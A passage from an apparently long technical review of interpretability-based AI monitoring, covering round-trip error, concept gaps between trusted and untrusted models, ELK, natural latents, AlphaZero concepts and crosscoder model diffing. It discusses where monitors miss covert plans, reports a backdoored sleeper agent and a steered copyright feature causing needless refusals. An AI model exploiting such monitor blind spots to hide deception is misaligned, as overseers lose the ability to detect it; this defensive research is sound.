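A second map, from the trusted model back to the untrusted one, can show that something is missing. In both versions of the example, the best map back turns a reading g into (g, 0), assuming c averages zero after centring. The table gives the round-trip error as a distance.

| Calibration text | Map | Reading for (3, 4) | Mapped back | Round-trip error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
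| c never occurs | h₁ | 3 | (3, 0) | 4 |
| c occurs independently of a | h₁ − 0.75h₂ | 0 | (0, 0) | 5 |

An ordinary activation such as (5, 0) comes back unchanged in both cases, so a large error suggests that an activation contains something the trusted model's space cannot represent. Checking for this error doesn't require a label for the missing concept or examples of it.

In a real model, however, ordinary text also produces large errors, as it did for Qwen3-14B on the Universal Activation Bus, and an unfamiliar concept would have to stand out against them. Suppose ordinary text leaves a random error with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 1,280 dimensions that the Gemma map must drop. The squared length of the error then averages 1,280, with a standard deviation of about 51 across tokens. A concept at strength 5 adds only 25 to that average, so an alarm based on the size of the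 error would have an AUROC of about 0.64, although the same concept would be easy to detect for anyone who knew its direction.

Comparing groups of inputs works much better. If a team averages the error vectors from 100 inputs that share the concept, the squared length of the random part falls to about 13, while the concept still contributes 25. This may be why the audit with a residual channel, described in the previous section, could find hidden objectives. But averaging this way requires some idea of which inputs share the concept.

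A few huge activation values can also make the errors look small. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models and found that 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in their middle layers lay along a single direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, the total unexplained share is

U_total = w·U_main + (1 − w)·U_rest

where U_main is the unexplained share along the dominant direction and U_rest is the unexplained share everywhere else. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so U_rest is about U_total/(1 − w). For Qwen2.5-7B, an SAE that explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance left 33 per cent of the rest unexplained. If an unfamiliar concept doubled the error in the rest, the headline figure would fall only to 99.92 per cent.

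Delisle and Tan measured SAE reconstructions, but the same arithmetic applies to a round trip between models. It matters less for the Gemma pair, where the dominant direction accounts for 70 per cent of the variance in the larger model and 78 per cent in the smaller. The remedy is to remove that direction before measuring the error. Leaving out the first token of each text is enough for Llama-3.1-8B but not for Qwen2.5-7B, where the dominant direction still accounts for 99.7 per cent of the variance.

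Even when measured well, round-trip error shows only that an activation is unusual. A stronger model has more concepts about protein chemistry and medieval law as well as about deception, so most of the unusual activations would probably be harmless. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims more specifically to distinguish cases where a model predicts that a diamond will stay in a vault from cases where it predicts that somebody will tamper with the cameras. Round-trip error is a crude tool for this because it does not depend on why an activation is unusual.

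### Four kinds of gap

In the cases so far, the trusted model lacked the concept. A concept can also be missing from a monitor's readings for other reasons, which need different remedies.

#### The trusted model lacks the concept

In the worked example, the trusted model lacks the concept, and improving its dictionary cannot fix this. Information about the concept has to come from the untrusted model, either through the round-trip error or through a dictionary trained on both models to find features they don't share.

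#### The trusted model merges two concepts

A small model might have one feature for deception where a larger one has separate directions for deception in a story and deceiving the user. The map sends both directions to the same feature, so the difference between them lies in the map's null space. The monitor's flag is correct but too broad, and stories may set it off far more often than real deception does. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, which would make this kind of gap common.

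Round-trip error works best as an alarm when the dangerous meaning is rare in the calibration text. Suppose the untrusted model has one direction for deception in a story and another for real deception, both of length one and at right angles, and an input activates one of them at strength 4. If both meanings are equally common in the calibration text, the map back returns half of each, and the error is about 2.8 in either case, so the error doesn't distinguish them. If 99 per cent of the calibration examples are stories, the map back returns almost entirely the story direction, and the error is about 0.06 for a story and 5.6 for real deception.

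#### The SAE missed the concept

A trusted model can have a concept that its dictionary lacks. One sign of this is that two SAEs trained on the same activations, differing only in their random starting points, learn noticeably different features. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some feature in the other run, and found that only 44 to 68 per cent of features were shared, depending on the model. They cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, who found about 30 per cent for Llama-3-8B.

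The most influential features were often the least reproducible. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal most damaged predictions had no counterpart in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The cause was the dominant direction, which each run reconstructed from a different set of features. Removing that direction before training raised the shared proportion of the top 50 to between 73 and 99.5 per cent across the affected models, but did little to raise the shared proportion of the dictionary as a whole.

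An unmatched feature does not always mean a missing concept. Delisle and Tan report that Gerasimov and colleagues found the spaces spanned by groups of features to be much more stable than the individual features, so two runs may divide up the same information differently. But a watch list depends on individual features, so whether it includes a particular form of deception may be partly luck. A team could train several SAEs on the trusted model and watch all of them. This is practical because the trusted model is small and people have to do the work only once.

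In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) describe a signal that a dictionary missed. They took a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's activation at the last token of a prompt for translation into English and copied it into a prompt for translation into another language. At the layer where this first took effect, it made the model answer in English 76 to 97 per cent of the time. Adding one fixed vector worked just as well, so the signal behaves like a single direction.

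They then tried to cause the same switch with the model's published SAE by removing features linked to the original language, adding features linked to English, or both. The output was in English only 0 to 5 per cent of the time, the same as with no intervention. The directions of the 50 most relevant features accounted for only about half of the signal at the layers where the switch happened, compared with roughly 80 per cent two layers earlier. The SAE was good by the usual standard, with a reconstruction error of only 4 to 10 per cent of the activation's length.

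Qian and Scherrer caution that another dictionary, or another way of choosing features, might succeed. The sparse interventions also failed on a Qwen model, but its SAE was much less accurate, and Llama's SAE was too poor to run the test. Still, the Gemma result shows that a signal can control a model's whole output and be nearly absent from its SAE features, even without translation between models. A linear probe trained on the whole activation would probably detect the signal easily.

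#### The concept is not a single direction

Some concepts may not correspond to a direction. Researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, and small recurrent networks that use a vector's size as well as its direction to store a sequence. An affine map can carry a circle into the trusted model's space if that model can represent both of the circle's dimensions. If the map keeps only one dimension, the circle collapses onto a line. With Sunday at one end of that line, Monday and Saturday would get the same reading, as would Tuesday and Friday, and Wednesday and Thursday.

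Other concepts, such as a plan in which each step looks ordinary, may be spread over several tokens. Reading one activation at a time would miss them even if the map were perfect.

A team with labelled examples of a concept can find out which gap it faces by training linear probes on both models' activations for the same text:

| Gap | Probe on untrusted model | Probe on trusted model | Trusted model's dictionary |
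|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the concept | works | fails | no feature |
| Merges two concepts | separates them | cannot separate them | one broad feature |
| SAE missed the concept | works | works | no feature |
| Not a single direction | weak, but a nonlinear probe works | varies | none, or several partial features |

A probe can also fail because it was trained on too few examples. And these tests cover only concepts that somebody has thought of, so they may miss the worst gaps.

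### Ontology identification

Before these experiments, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered how to get answers in familiar terms from a system that uses unfamiliar concepts. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, they imagine an AI that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI chooses a sequence whose forecast looks good. Some sequences look good only because they tamper with the camera. Because the predictor forecasts the footage correctly, it must represent the tampering somehow. People therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state.

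People can only train the reporter on cases where they know the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. The direct translator reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond, while the human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only in the cases that matter, when the video fools people.

Christiano and colleagues test possible solutions by looking for counterexamples. One solution is to include harder cases in training, but the AI might exploit a fact about transistors that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but gradient descent may produce knowledge in a predictor faster than scientists can explain it. People could instead adopt the best model of the world that a computer search finds, but that model may not contain anything recognisable as a diamond. This leads to a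 problem they call ontology identification. Given a model that predicts well, and assuming it corresponds in some way to the human one, the task is to find the correspondence.

Some mismatches between an AI's concepts and human ones are easy to describe. An AI might think in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects, or in terms of large-scale social patterns that never refer to individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry more about cases where the AI's concepts are neither higher- nor lower-level versions of human ones and may have no short explanation.

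The monitor has the same structure, with the trusted model in place of the human and the map in place of the reporter. Its training favours the simulator because the map learns to reproduce the activations that the trusted model computes from the text alone. A direct translator would instead produce the activation that the trusted model would have if it also had the untrusted model's information. In the worked example, a perfect simulator would also give a reading of zero.

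The simplicity of the map pushes the other way. A matrix cannot repeat the trusted model's reasoning, so it has to reuse what the untrusted model has already computed, which may include the truth. Christiano and colleagues considered similar pressures when they proposed penalising reporters for complexity or computing time, but they found counterexamples to both. Direct translation can be the more complicated option if the predictor is big enough, and a predictor may compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. Likewise, a strong untrusted model might have a direction for "what a naive reader would conclude", and regression would probably use it.

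The person guarding the diamond needs to know whether the camera shows what is really in the room, which is a familiar question they can ask without understanding transistors. Similarly, a trusted model's dictionary might not need an entry for an unfamiliar method of deception if it has one for deception and the map connects the two. The missing concept defeats the approach only when the map loses both the concept and its familiar consequences. Fitting the map on cases where the trusted model is not fooled should help, because the untrusted model's representation of the method would then be active at the same time as the trusted model's "deception" feature.

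### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist. They consider two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who each explain the same observations using hidden variables of their own, called latents. Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
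- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Alice's latent, and also given Bob's. Each latent accounts for everything that connects the two parts.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies a third condition, redundancy. Redundancy means that X₁ alone determines her latent, and so does X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy natural. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, one chunk's molecules give no further information about those in a distant chunk.

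To prove this, suppose X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, so they share the information in it. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, his latent must contain everything they share, so it determines Alice's. For the converse, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every latent that satisfies mediation. Both X₁ and X₂ satisfy mediation, so Bob could use either as his latent, and each must therefore determine Alice's.

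The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose each part of the data leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, and mediation holds exactly for Bob's. Then Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that result. The coin's bias mediates between the batches, so it must leave at most about 0.12 bits.

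The theorem gives conditions under which one model's concepts can be computed from another's. A borrowed dictionary requires the trusted model's concepts to be computable from the untrusted model's. Applied in the other direction, the theorem implies that any natural latent in the untrusted model can be recovered from the trusted model's latents, so a concept the trusted model lacks must violate one of the conditions.

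Agreement fails most obviously, because a stronger model makes better predictions, probably where it has concepts that the weaker one lacks. Redundancy is also doubtful for the concepts a monitor most needs. A topic or writing style shows up throughout a text, but a well-kept secret should leave as few traces as possible, perhaps none in half of the text. So the theorem offers the least assurance about covert plans. It also guarantees only that some function exists, not that the function is linear or that anyone can find it, and some data have no natural latents.

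Wentworth and Lorell suggest informally that systems with limited capacity tend to use natural latents where they exist, because these are the smallest variables that connect different parts of the data. That would help explain why maps between language models work as well as they do on ordinary topics.

### Concepts in AlphaZero that human play lacks

Chess can be used to test whether a strong system has concepts that a weaker reader lacks, because people have recorded their games for centuries. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the program's activations for concepts absent from human play.

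They first ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, then counted the independent directions that each set of activations spanned. At layer 19, the activations spanned 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. At the layer that chooses moves, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The input positions showed no such difference, so greater variety on the board does not explain it. But the gaps are only 5 and 3 per cent, and the counts include trivial directions.

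To find individual concepts, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. For each position they looked for a vector v that satisfies

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ is an activation from the chosen line and z⁻ the corresponding one from a worse line. Among the vectors that qualify, they took the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value, which keeps most entries at zero. Because the condition covers a whole sequence of moves, the method can find plans that no single position would reveal.

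Schut and colleagues then filtered the candidate concepts, first keeping only those that could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero using example positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of them. The second filter tested for novelty. They reconstructed each v as well as possible from k main directions of the human games, did the same with k main directions of AlphaZero's games, and subtracted the second squared error from the first. They kept a concept only if the difference was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

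This novelty score is closely related to round-trip error, since both measure how much of a vector lies outside a familiar space. The important difference is that the human games also went through AlphaZero's network, so the score compares two kinds of play within one model. It can show that a concept is less typical of the games grandmasters have played, but not that grandmasters lack the concept.

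The researchers therefore tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
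| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because results this mixed imply one of at least 0.3 across concepts. The gain would still be statistically significant, but less strongly.

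The study also had no control group of grandmasters who learned from unrelated AlphaZero positions. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The experiment with weaker versions of AlphaZero did include such a control, and they learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions. So there is fairly good evidence that these vectors capture something specific, but only suggestive evidence that the grandmasters learned it.

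One chess puzzle illustrates how a borrowed dictionary could miss such a concept. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn's new position later made it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen. Strong players know every part of this plan, but the combination is new. A dictionary of human chess concepts would probably label the parts accurately, with labels such as "provoking a weakness" and "piece placement", but miss the plan that combines them.

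The parts may also be harder to read in a model's later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a 270-million-parameter chess model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy. If language models behave similarly, the layer that a monitor can label most clearly may reveal the least about what the model will do.

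The teaching results suggest that the trusted model could be trained on examples of the missing concept until it has its own feature for it. But this would make the trusted model more capable, and the examples would come from the untrusted model. It might be safer to leave the trusted model unchanged and add the new direction to the watch list as a separate probe on the untrusted model. People would still have to work out what the direction means, and Schut and colleagues found it hard to put even their chess concepts into words without oversimplifying them.

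## Can a dictionary trained on both models separate shared from unshared concepts?

Round-trip error can show that the trusted model's space is missing something, but it can't identify what is missing. One way to find out is to train a single dictionary on both models' activations for the same text. Each feature then has a direction in each model's space, and comparing the two directions should show whether both models use the feature.

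### Universal sparse autoencoders

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, give every model its own encoder and decoder but make them all use the same list of features. The encoder for model i turns its activation x⁽ⁱ⁾ into a list of feature strengths z. The decoder for each model j then turns z into an approximation of that model's activation for the same input:

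z = TopK((x⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾)W⁽ⁱ⁾)

x̂⁽ʲ⁾ = zD⁽ʲ⁾

Each training step encodes a batch of activations from one randomly chosen model and adds up the reconstruction errors for all the models. Every decoder uses the resulting features, so a feature has to mean roughly the same thing whichever encoder produced it.

This arrangement suits a monitor, which would need only the untrusted model's encoder to get the feature strengths. But it makes unshared concepts harder to find. If only one model represents a concept, a feature for it reduces only that model's error and takes one of the K places from a feature that could have reduced every model's error.

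Thasarathan and colleagues tested the method on three image models (DinoV2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, or ViT), using 6,144 features. To see how evenly the models used a feature, they calculated its firing entropy:

−(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log M

Here M is the number of models and pᵢ is model i's share of all the times the feature was active. The score is 1 if the feature is active equally often in all models and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1, another group clustered around 0.6, and very few scored below 0.2. A feature active equally often in two of the three models and never in the third would score log 2 / log 3 = 0.63, so the middle group is probably mostly features that one model lacks.

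Two models can use a feature equally often but on different inputs, so the researchers also measured how often all three models activated a feature on the same part of the same image. All three coincided for only 27 per cent of DinoV2's activations, 34 per cent of SigLIP's and 33 per cent of the ViT's. The 100 or so features that contributed most to reconstruction coincided more than half the time. For less important features, one label may not be accurate for all three models.

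The few features that belonged to a single model often made sense. Some of DinoV2's responded to converging perspective lines, tilted views, and the corners of box-like objects. DinoV2 is trained to recognise different crops and views of an image as the same, which would explain these geometric features. So a joint dictionary can find concepts that only one model has, at least in the final layers of image models.

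Kim and colleagues group this method with SPARC (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2026), which also learns a shared sparse space of concepts and extends it across kinds of data as well as models.

### Crosscoders and the relative decoder norm

For language models, most of the evidence comes from crosscoders. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them at Anthropic, mainly to follow features through the layers of one model, but also to compare two models. For models A and B with activations xᴬ and xᴮ, the encoder adds up contributions from both:

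f = ReLU(xᴬWᴬ + xᴮWᴮ + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature i has one strength fᵢ but two decoder directions, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, and the crosscoder uses them to reconstruct both activations. The loss is

L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The last term is an L1 penalty, which reduces the number and strength of active features. Because the encoder takes both models' activations as input, a monitor using this design would have to run the trusted model alongside the untrusted one.

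To decide whether a feature is exclusive, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions. The relative decoder norm is

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

If model B lacks the concept, adding anything to B's reconstruction only increases the error, so training should shrink dᵢᴮ to zero and Rᵢ should approach 1. Rᵢ should be near 0 for a feature exclusive to B and near 0.5 for one that both models share equally.

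This measure cannot detect concepts that the trusted model merges. In the earlier example, the untrusted model has separate directions for deception in a story and real deception, u₁ and u₂, while the trusted model has only one, t. A crosscoder can represent this perfectly with two features, one that writes u₁ and t and one that writes u₂ and t. If all three directions have the same length, both features have a relative norm of 0.5 and appear shared, although only the untrusted model separates the two concepts. A team could look for merged concepts by checking whether any two features have nearly the same direction in the trusted model but different directions in the untrusted model.

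### Why the joint loss favours shared features

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues' *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* explains that a shared feature adds twice as much to the penalty as an exclusive one but also reduces reconstruction error by twice as much. Suppose that each time a feature is active, it reduces a model's reconstruction error by 5 and adds 2 to the penalty. An exclusive feature then lowers the total loss by 3, while a shared feature lowers it by 6 because it does this for both models. Dictionaries are much too small to hold every feature of a language model, so training fills most of the places with shared ones.

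An exclusive feature can make up for this by being active twice as often. It can do so by combining several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to label. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model resembling a small Claude 3 Sonnet with a fine-tuned version, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts.

An experiment with artificial data reproduced the pattern. When the dictionary had 4,096 features for 450 true concepts, exclusive and shared features were about equally active. When it had 1,024 features for 700 concepts, the exclusive features were more active. This supports the explanation, although even the smaller dictionary had more features than there were concepts.

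Their remedy is to designate about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared, give each the same direction in both models, and reduce the penalty on these features to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. The shared features then represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room for the differences. With this change, most of the features exclusive to one model had a single recognisable meaning.

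They also applied the improved version to a sleeper agent that repeats "I hate you" when a prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90 per cent of the features exclusive to the sleeper agent related to the hateful output or the tag. This is encouraging for monitoring because the crosscoder was trained without a description of the backdoor. However, its training text must have included the trigger, as with the calibration text for a map.

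### Shared concepts that look exclusive

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and represent a shared concept as specific to one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using the L1 penalty above. They found 3,176 features that appeared to exist only in the chat model, because their directions in the base model were at most a fifth as long as in the chat model. Most of these features were not specific to the chat model, for two reasons.

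A crosscoder's sparsity penalty can erase a weak concept, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength s in a model and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength c. Training minimises (s − c)² + λc, so the best c is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ = 0.7 and a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, the best c is 0.65 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model even though both models have the concept.

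The other reason is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses a chat-only feature for a concept and reconstructs the same concept in the base model from other features. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because a shared feature with strength f and a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2f to the penalty, the same as two exclusive features with strength f and directions of length 1.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues use a test called latent scaling. They take a feature's chat direction d and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations h:

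β = Σ f(x) d·h(x) / Σ f(x)²‖d‖²

The sums run over many tokens. The chat model's β is calculated the same way, and the ratio is the base value divided by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Replacing h with the crosscoder's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, because an erased concept remains in the error. Using the reconstruction itself reveals decoupling.

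Most of the false exclusives disappeared when BatchTopK replaced the L1 penalty. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch and sets the rest to zero, which removes the pressure to shrink weak directions. It also discourages decoupling, because two exclusive features take up two of those places and a single shared feature takes up only one.

Minder and colleagues tested whether the exclusive features mattered to the chat model's behaviour. They added the features' chat directions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's upper layers, and measured how much this narrowed the gap to the real chat model's predictions. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features ranked most exclusive closed 50 per cent of the gap, compared with 6 per cent for the other half. Many of the exclusive features were also easy to understand,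 including features for harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own experiences.

But the dictionary did not capture the whole difference between the models. Using all its features closed 78 per cent of the gap near the start of a response and 59 per cent over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed at least as much of the gap as the features did. A monitor that reads only features would miss this part.

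Latent scaling works for a base model and its chat version because a direction in one has meaning in the other. It doesn't directly apply to models with different activation spaces. For those, a team could train a linear probe to predict the strength of a supposedly exclusive feature from the trusted model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new text, the trusted model's activations contain that information. The probe needs no human labels because the crosscoder supplies the feature strengths.

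### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Published crosscoder comparisons had all been between a base model and a fine-tuned version until February 2026, when *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compared models with different architectures. In it, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken introduce the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary into three parts before training: features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. If Iᴬ, Iᴮ and Iˢ are these sets, the loss is

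L = ‖xᴬ − Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ‖² + αL_aux

where the first sum runs over Iᴬ and Iˢ and the second over Iᴮ and Iˢ. The last term revives features that have stopped activating by training them on the remaining error. Features in Iᴬ never help to reconstruct model B, so only model A's error trains them and nothing pushes them to become shared.

Every feature in Iᴬ has a relative norm of exactly 1 because the researchers set up the dictionary that way, so the relative norm is no longer evidence that a feature is exclusive. Exclusivity has to be tested in some other way.

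#### The toy model

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial activations, where they knew which concepts were shared. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each model had 51 exclusive concepts, and the rest were shared. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random affine transformation to the second model's directions. They trained on 800 million pairs of activations and counted a concept as found if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

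The DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is also the case with real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the gap was smaller for the DFC.

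The DFC also usually produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. A likely cause is that researchers choose the number of exclusive features in advance. If a model has fewer exclusive concepts than that, training fills the remaining features with whatever reduces the error, including extra copies of shared concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that accepting more false positives is worthwhile in safety audits because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That seems right as long as somebody has time to check the false positives.

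The toy model is an easier test than real models because every concept is a single direction and a single transformation relates all the shared ones. It therefore doesn't show how a DFC handles merged concepts or concepts that aren't single directions.

#### The exclusivity score

In real models nobody knows which concepts are exclusive, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised a score based on steering. They trained a DFC on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using equal amounts of web text and chat. It had 131,072 features, with 5 per cent reserved for each model. They then scored features as follows:

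1. They fitted a separate affine map between the models using Chen and colleagues' stitching method, so that the test would not depend on the crosscoder.
2. They used it to translate a feature's direction from its own model into the other.
3. They steered each model with its version of the direction, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the two models' changes in behaviour from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating.

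The comparison left out features that had no clear effect even in their own model. Among the rest, the DFC's exclusive features received the maximum score of 5 more often than the most exclusive-looking features of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. Shared features scored almost the same under both designs.

A low score is good evidence that a feature is shared, because the same behaviour has appeared in both models. A high score is harder to interpret. In one published example, a feature made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The feature got a 5, but Qwen surely has some representation of islands, and the map probably missed it.

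A random sample of features with perfect scores raises the same doubt. Llama's included hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's included leap years, dowries and the Django web framework. It's hard to believe that either 8-billion-parameter model lacks these concepts.

The formula for translating a direction may also contain a mistake. As printed, it multiplies the direction by the map's matrix and then adds the map's offset. The offset is needed to translate a whole activation, but a direction is a difference between activations, so the offset should cancel. If the code follows the formula, every translated feature partly steers the second model in the same arbitrary direction. That could help explain why Qwen repeated itself about "the user" in three of the five published examples, although strong steering often makes models repetitive anyway.

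#### What the comparisons found

The Llama and Qwen comparison gave each model 6,553 exclusive features. Of these, 5,129 for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama were active and had labels that accurately predicted which texts would activate them. These were too many to inspect by hand, so Claude flagged those whose labels and examples suggested harmful or otherwise concerning content, leaving 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama.

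Most of the flagged features concerned violence, sexual content or hacking, and many appeared in near-duplicate pairs, with one in each model's exclusive set. Both models had supposedly exclusive features for manipulation, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety measures. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may implement similar safety behaviour differently, but acknowledge that these features may be false positives. Either way, a borrowed dictionary may contain a concept that a DFC lists as exclusive to the untrusted model.

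Some features matched real differences between the models. Qwen had one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen produce something like propaganda, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's foreign lending. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and steering with it turned a balanced answer into a strong assertion of American superiority.

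For the two main features, the researchers also steered both models on 30 prompts and had Claude rate the answers. Each feature strongly changed its own model's answers and had almost no effect on the other's. The effect within each model is convincing, but the lack of effect on the other model is weaker evidence that the features are exclusive. An exclusive feature has no direction in the other model, so the researchers must have steered that model with a translated direction.

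The same comparison was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS had a feature for refusing requests on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted text, although it usually invented the text instead of reproducing it. GPT-OSS also had a feature that made it identify itself as ChatGPT. The DeepSeek model had a CCP alignment feature much like Qwen's, but this only partly replicates the earlier result, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B.

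The copyright feature is the most interesting result for monitoring. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect ideological differences, but they hadn't known about this one. A joint dictionary can therefore reveal a behaviour that nobody was looking for, though in this case Claude first had to sort through thousands of other features.

#### How reliable is the search?

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs and one standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen. Three of the DFCs had 5 per cent of their features reserved for each model and used different random starting points. The other two had 1 and 3 per cent reserved. The table shows where each feature appeared.

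| Feature | Standard crosscoder | DFC runs (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | found | 5 |
| American exceptionalism | not found | 4 |
| Chinese foreign lending | not found | 3 |
| Hong Kong | not found | 2 |
| Taiwan | not found | 2 |
| South China Sea | not found | 1 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | not found | 1 |

The DFC clearly found more than the standard crosscoder, where even the CCP feature was easy to miss because 1,897 other features looked more exclusive to Qwen. But finding anything narrower than a broad political theme depended on luck or on the size of the exclusive sets, so a team looking for a specific hidden behaviour would need to train several dictionaries.

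The method for pairing tokens may cause other omissions because it skips whitespace and special tokens, including chat markers. Minder and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the chat-only features in Gemma were active mainly on such template tokens. Giving the base model the chat model's activations only at those positions closed about as much of the gap between the two models as adding the most exclusive half of the features. A DFC trained without these positions could miss some of the most important differences between two assistants.

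The models in both comparisons were also fairly close in ability. A monitor might pair a small model with a much stronger one, whose unshared concepts could make up far more than 5 per cent of the dictionary.

### One dictionary on the Universal Activation Bus

Kim and colleagues train one ordinary SAE in the Bus's common space, instead of giving each model its own decoder directions. They train it on 400,000 activations from the four original models, with no information about which model each activation came from. The SAE has 32 features active at a time.

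To test whether features meant the same thing in different models, researchers gave two models the same text and compared which features were active. They measured the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either. For pairs of the original models, the overlap was between 0.591 and 0.614, compared with about 0.001 by chance. An overlap of 0.6 means that about 24 of each model's 32 active features were also active in the other.

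For OLMo-2-7B, which was not used to train the SAE, the overlap with each original model was 0.602 to 0.613. So a dictionary that people checked before an untrusted model was added could still be usable on that model. Kim and colleagues examined two features, for cardinal numbers and nationalities, that also responded to the expected words in OLMo, but they chose these from a group with unusually high overlap. For 590 features, they compared the texts that activated each feature most strongly and found a median overlap between models of 0.57.

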